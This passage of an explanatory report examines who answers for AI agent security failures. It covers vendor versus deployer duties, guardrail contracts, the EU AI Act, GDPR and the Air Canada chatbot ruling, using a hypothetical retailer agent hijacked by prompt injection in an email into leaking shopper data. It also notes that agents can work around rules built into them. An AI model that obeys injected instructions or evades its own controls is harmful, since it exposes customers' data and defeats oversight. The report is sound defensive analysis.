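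Vellante and Case want every step and handoff to have a named owner, a record that nobody can alter and an agreed recovery plan before the agent goes live. They would divide ownership between the vendor and the customer rather than give every step to one party. The vendor would be responsible for the integrity of its platform, including safe and tested defaults, audit records and honest reporting of incidents. The customer would be responsible for what it wants the agent to achieve, how much authority it delegates and who can restart the business after an incident. The vendor and customer would share duties such as preserving evidence, setting the thresholds for human approval and containing an attack.

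They also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Responsibility belongs to whoever performs a task, accountability to whoever must answer for the result, and liability to whoever bears the cost. Contracts and law decide who is liable, as CoSAI also acknowledges about its own framework.

The contrast between layers and chains is less sharp than Vellante and Case suggest. Agent 3SRM, published eleven weeks earlier, already combined ten layers with accountability chains and an owner for all the agent's actions. Vellante and Case's additions mostly concern recovery. Suppose a hijacked agent has issued refunds, changed addresses and emailed shoppers for a day before anyone notices. Restoring yesterday's database would delete real orders along with the false ones, and it wouldn't recall the emails. Only people who know the business can decide which of the day's changes were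 valid, so a security vendor can't take over that decision.

Stopping the agent may also be harder than it sounds. When Vellante and Case asked CrowdStrike, a large security company, about a kill switch, one of its executives replied that, as he understood the question, the company had no general one and relied on limiting what an agent is allowed to do. Before launch, the retailer should find out who can stop its agent outside working hours and how long that takes.

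The proposal is an argument by analysts who drew heavily on a CrowdStrike conference. They don't report any company that had fewer incidents or recovered faster after trying it. No such results are reported for the Alliance's and CoSAI's schemes either, so companies have to choose between them by how well each fits known cases.

### Accountability for what the customer can't see

The argument for holding the deployer accountable for outcomes is that the retailer chose to use an agent, knows what it is for and profits from it. But if the retailer alone is accountable, responsibility rests with the party that has the least visibility into the system. The retailer can't inspect the classifier or stop it from changing, and it depends on the platform for a complete log, which Copilot's customers didn't always get.

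Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes what can happen when a provider declines its share of responsibility. The writer's company reported flaws in several AI tools that let outsiders steal data or corrupt an AI system's memory. The vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem wasn't theirs, because they considered issues such as prompt injection outside the scope of their security programmes. If vendors take this position and accountability must stay with the Agent Owner, nobody able to repair the flaw would have to answer for it.

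Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, so not every provider behaves this way. But under its definition of a vulnerability, Microsoft may not provide a fix if a customer reports only that Prompt Shields misses a certain kind of message.

Some schemes assign duties to people who are even less able to see what is happening. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, describes agent security as a responsibility that developers and deployers share with users, but a user such as the retailer's clerk may see no sign of an attack. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, on the website of a professional association for IT auditors, compares the customer to a driver, who must control what goes into the system and check what comes out. But the retailer can't control what strangers write to its mailbox, and a driver's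 responsibility for speeding doesn't relieve the manufacturer of responsibility for the brakes.

A fairer arrangement would keep the retailer accountable to its shoppers and make the provider accountable to the retailer for the controls the provider runs. To hold the provider accountable, the retailer needs evidence about those controls. CoSAI says a customer should get at least an independent audit report, a summary of hired testers' attempts to break in, and commitments on how quickly the provider responds to incidents. It also lists guardrail configurations as evidence for the platform layer, and these could show what a guardrail inspects.

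Neither list includes how often the guardrail catches attacks in tool responses or flags harmless responses. A provider could hand over everything CoSAI asks for, and the retailer still couldn't tell whether the guardrail stops nine attacks in ten or only half. The retailer should also ask for notice before the provider changes the classifier, a list of the tools the guardrail covers, and permission to test it at a realistic volume. A large bank might get all this in a negotiation, but a shop that accepts the standard online terms probably won't unless enough larger customers demand it first.

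## What deployers assume, and what contracts and law say

After a leak, the retailer's legal position depends on the contract it accepted and the law that protects its shoppers. It is hard to tell how many deployers realise this, because recent surveys include questions about who inside a company is responsible for AI agents, but hardly ever about what people think a provider's guardrail covers.

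### What the surveys asked

In the 2020 cloud survey cited by Sisodia and Khan, few respondents fully understood their share of the security work. None of the agent surveys below included an equivalent question about guardrails, so they don't show whether deployers understand guardrails better or worse than they understood the cloud.

The surveys do show that companies rely on the providers. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often protected AI with general security tools they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came second, ahead of controls built in-house and specialist AI security products.

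Respondents most often named agents' identities and "runtime AI data" as their biggest worries. Runtime AI data means the prompts, retrieved content and memory that an agent works from, which would include the shopper's email. Both were among the assets least likely to have a dedicated control, so many of these professionals seem to know about the gap but haven't closed it yet.

The chief information security officer (CISO) or a central security team was primarily accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable.

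Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports who takes responsibility when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT does at 28 percent of organisations, development or engineering at 25 percent, and business or product owners at 18 percent, all of which are within the deployer. Another 15 percent are unsure. The remaining 14 percent may include a few respondents who named somebody else, but there is no sign that many expect the provider to take responsibility.

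Vague wording makes other results hard to use. According to State of AI, a website that collects such figures, 82 percent of 1,000 respondents in a study by IBM and Palo Alto Networks called AI security a shared responsibility. They could have meant sharing it with a provider or with their own IT department.

For *the governance gap*, the investment firm Georgian asked 252 technical decision makers, "Which AI guardrails does your organization currently have in place?" Human approval was the most common answer, at 75 percent, followed by isolated test environments at 56 percent. Six percent had none. The reported answers don't include a provider's content filter, and most respondents evidently counted human approval as a guardrail.

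The survey that comes closest to measuring what deployers believe is also the least reliably sourced, because it comes from an anonymous repost of VentureBeat's *the agent security gap*. According to the repost, companies mostly secure agents with the AI and cloud providers' own controls and rate their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5. Most of them also planned to change tools within a year, which is odd given that rating.

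Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 57 percent of organisations using Amazon Bedrock had no safety guardrails configured. Orca sells cloud security, and some of these organisations may have been experimenting or using another company's guardrail. Bedrock's guardrails don't run by default, but the figure doesn't show how many of the organisations assumed they did.

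An exchange on Microsoft's support site shows how that assumption can arise. In September 2025, a user who wanted an agent to have "the same guardrails as with normal model deployments" couldn't find the setting and posted *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?* (Skytt, 2025). A Microsoft moderator replied that customers could not attach a content filter to an agent, but could attach one to the underlying model, and that it would then work with the agent.

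Skytt accepted the answer, which solved the stated problem of filtering user prompts and model responses. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned tool responses, where a third party's instructions would arrive. Microsoft later added guardrails for agents. Skytt is only one customer, and asked before relying on the feature, so the exchange doesn't prove that others misunderstood it.

### What the standard contracts promise

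The retailer accepts AWS's Customer Agreement (2026) when it clicks a button or starts using a service. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". The retailer is responsible for "properly configuring and using the Services" and for everything that happens under its account, except where AWS's breach of the agreement caused it.

AWS provides its services "AS IS", with no warranty that they will be free of errors or that content will be secure. AWS would therefore not break any promise about accuracy if its prompt-attack filter missed half of the attacks.

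If AWS did break the agreement, the retailer could recover little. Neither side owes the other for lost profits, lost customers or damaged goodwill. The agreement caps other damages at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. If the retailer spends $500 a month on the services behind its agent, the limit is $6,000, however many customer records the agent leaks.

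This limit also protects the retailer, but it doesn't cover what the retailer must pay to defend and compensate AWS if an outsider brings a claim over the retailer's use of the services. The retailer could end up paying more if a shopper sued AWS over the leaked address than if the shopper sued the retailer.

AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) also makes customers and their users responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of its AI services. For agents that make payments through AgentCore Payments, the 11 May version of AWS's Service Terms (2026) makes the customer "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability". The customer must also test and monitor the agent and add safeguards such as human approval where appropriate.

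*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report for executives, based on interviews with 154 of them. The report recommends keeping people accountable for outcomes and setting security limits outside the agent, because agents can work around rules built into them. The advice is sound, although AWS has an interest in customers accepting it.

Microsoft's standard Customer Agreement is similar. It warrants that an online service will meet its service-level agreement, which mostly concerns availability, and limits damages to roughly a year's payments for the product. Google disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *google cloud terms*. None of the three companies warrants a detection rate in its standard terms.

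A security questionnaire would probably not give an AWS customer an enforceable detection rate, because the AWS Customer Agreement excludes additional terms that come from questionnaires or requests for proposals. If AWS wrote in a questionnaire that its filter caught 95 percent of attacks, the customer could use the figure to choose a product but might be unable to enforce it. A negotiated contract could include the figure as a binding term, along with the test set used to measure it.

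Customers can at least measure the rate themselves. AWS permits benchmarks of its services, and anyone who publishes one must include everything needed to repeat it. Unit 42's comparison of three unnamed platforms would have been more useful to buyers if it had followed that rule. However, AWS's Responsible AI Policy forbids using the services "to intentionally circumvent safety filters". A retailer that plants attacks in copies of its own email is plainly testing, but a team planning an adaptive attack on the filter should get AWS's written permission.

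Terms also change often. ConductAtlas' *aws service terms*, a page that tracks AWS's revisions with machine-written summaries, lists 16 changes between May and October 2026. One, in September, removed the "Preview" label from AgentCore Payments. AWS can change its Customer Agreement by posting a new version, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. It promises a year's notice before discontinuing an important feature, but that promise doesn't cover classifier updates.

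### Previews

Providers often release checks for agents as previews first, and preview features come with even fewer promises. Microsoft offers previews in Foundry's compliance tools "without a service-level agreement" and doesn't recommend them for production. Its agent guardrails, including the tool checks, were still in preview in August 2026.

AWS tells customers not to process sensitive data with previews unless it has said otherwise. It also treats what customers learn from testing a preview as confidential, so the retailer couldn't warn others that a preview guardrail had missed its test attacks.

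Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* are stricter still. Customers may use these products only "for evaluation and testing purposes" and may not disclose the output to third parties, unless Google permits it in writing. A support agent discloses output to a third party every time it answers a shopper. Google exempts a list of products used with its Agent Platform, including some Gemini models. A retailer should check whether each preview component of its agent is on that list before the agent answers real mail.

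### When an indemnity requires filters

Providers do accept one large risk for some AI output, through a promise called an indemnity. If a third party claims that text or images from one of AWS's listed AI services infringe that party's copyright or similar rights, AWS will defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement, with no limit on the amount.

The customer loses AWS's indemnity if it fails "to enable available filters and other tools". Because that wording isn't limited to filters that detect copied material, AWS could argue that it includes the prompt-attack filter. A court might find it unreasonable, though, to refuse to cover a copyright claim because the customer hadn't screened for hidden instructions. Customers who use Amazon's own models without any guardrail should ask AWS which filters it means.

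Google's indemnity also excludes customers who disable or bypass the filters and other tools Google supplies. It covers only paid use and ends once the customer receives notice of an infringement claim, according to the copy of the clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Under Microsoft's version, the Customer Copyright Commitment, customers must keep certain filters on in some situations to stay covered.

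These promises cover copyright claims, so they wouldn't help the retailer with a leaked order history. The AWS promise covers Amazon's own models and services, so if the retailer's agent used Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, the retailer would have to look to Anthropic's terms even for copyright protection.

### Who is a provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also divides duties between providers and deployers, but it defines those terms differently from the cloud industry. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

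The retailer that builds a support agent for its clerks is probably both the provider and the deployer of that system, because a company can put a system into service for its own use. If the agent uses Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the general-purpose model and has separate duties, such as documenting the model for companies that build on it.

The Act's main security requirements apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. Answering questions about parcels isn't on the high-risk list. Providers of high-risk systems must make them resistant to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or output, a description that fits indirect prompt injection well. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

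A deployer can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It modifies the system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last could happen almost by accident, for example if the retailer bought a finished mail agent and its personnel department began using it to rank job applications. The retailer would then be the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody had written new code.

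High-risk status would also give the retailer a way to get better evidence about the guardrail. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. As the provider of such a system, the retailer could reasonably ask for detection rates, but the support agent doesn't give it the same right.

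In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system still applies from August 2026. If the agent answers shoppers directly, the retailer probably has to tell them it is an AI system.

AWS's policy makes the customer responsible for complying with the AI Act. That settles responsibility between AWS and the retailer, but it can't remove any duty the Act places on AWS itself.

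The Act also doesn't set up compensation for a shopper whose data has leaked. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software, but a breach of privacy alone doesn't trigger them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is still the more important law for leaked personal data.

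### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case decided in British Columbia in February 2024, the airline blamed its chatbot for wrong information about fares. After the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied after travelling and did not get the discount.

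Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The tribunal said that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

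The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case differs from one involving a hijacked agent. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and it gave bad information instead of taking a harmful action. If a stranger tricked the support agent, the retailer could argue that it had been careful and that the stranger caused the harm. But it couldn't expect to avoid liability by saying that the agent, not the company, had sent the email.

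Moffatt didn't sue the supplier of the chatbot's technology, so the tribunal didn't need to consider a provider's liability. A US federal court came closer to that question in July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions.

The judge let part of the case continue because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make it their agent in the legal sense. The judge did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated.

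The reasoning in *Mobley* could apply to a company that supplies a finished agent to make decisions for its customers. It is harder to apply to AWS's guardrail, which only classifies text for an agent that the retailer built. A US court would also need a different legal basis in a data leak case, because *Mobley* concerned discrimination law.

### If the support agent leaks a record

Suppose the retailer runs its agent on Bedrock and has set up the guardrail correctly. A stranger emails the agent, the guardrail checks the email and flags nothing, and the agent sends the stranger another shopper's address and order history. The stranger is most at fault, but is unlikely to be found or to have the money to pay damages.

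If the shopper lives in the EU, the retailer is the controller under the GDPR, because it decides why and how to use the data. AWS is normally a processor, which handles the data on the retailer's instructions. The retailer generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shopper can claim compensation from the retailer, and from AWS only if AWS broke a processor's duties or ignored the retailer's lawful instructions.

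A successful attack doesn't automatically make the retailer liable. In a December 2023 ruling on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak alone doesn't prove a data controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. It also held that a controller doesn't escape liability merely because outsiders caused the leak.

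In court, the retailer would have to explain why an agent that reads strangers' email could open any shopper's record and send email to any address. Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have warned publicly that filters will miss some prompt injections. A judge could reasonably conclude that a guardrail wasn't enough without limits on the agent's tools.

The table shows who would probably pay, assuming that the retailer's security proved inadequate and that AWS's standard terms apply.

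| Cost | Who pays first | Could the retailer recover it from AWS? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to the shopper | Retailer | Only if AWS also broke its duties, and usually up to 12 months' fees |
| Investigating the leak and warning shoppers | Retailer | Same |
| A regulator's fine for poor security | Retailer | Unlikely |
| Lost sales and reputation | Retailer | No |
| A shopper's claim against AWS | AWS | No, and AWS could pass its costs to the retailer |

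A missed attack probably isn't a breach by AWS, because AWS promised the retailer a filter and the filter ran. The retailer would have a better claim if AWS had failed to run the filter, or had known about a serious defect and left it in place, because the retailer could then argue that AWS's measures weren't "reasonable and appropriate". Even then, the agreement's limit on liability would usually apply, except to liability that the law doesn't allow AWS to limit.

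The Capital One breach ended in much the same way. Customers sued both the bank and AWS, and Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle, on top of the regulator's fine. A bank can survive that, but a mid-sized shop might not survive a proportionate bill. The retailer could buy insurance, after checking that the policy covers losses from an agent being tricked into misusing its legitimate access.

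Any claim against AWS would also need evidence of what the agent and the guardrail did. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, a security vendor, in which only 26 percent were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Stojan also cites a figure that 68 percent of organisations can't reliably tell an agent's activity from a person's in their logs, but warns about the vendor-sponsored surveys behind it.

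Security chiefs have a personal reason to fix this. In a survey of 600 by the security company Trellix, they reported worrying about their own liability (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). The retailer's security chief should keep the guardrail's verdict on each message together with the resulting tool calls and the settings in force that day. Without those records, the retailer couldn't show whether the filter had missed the stranger's email or had never inspected it.
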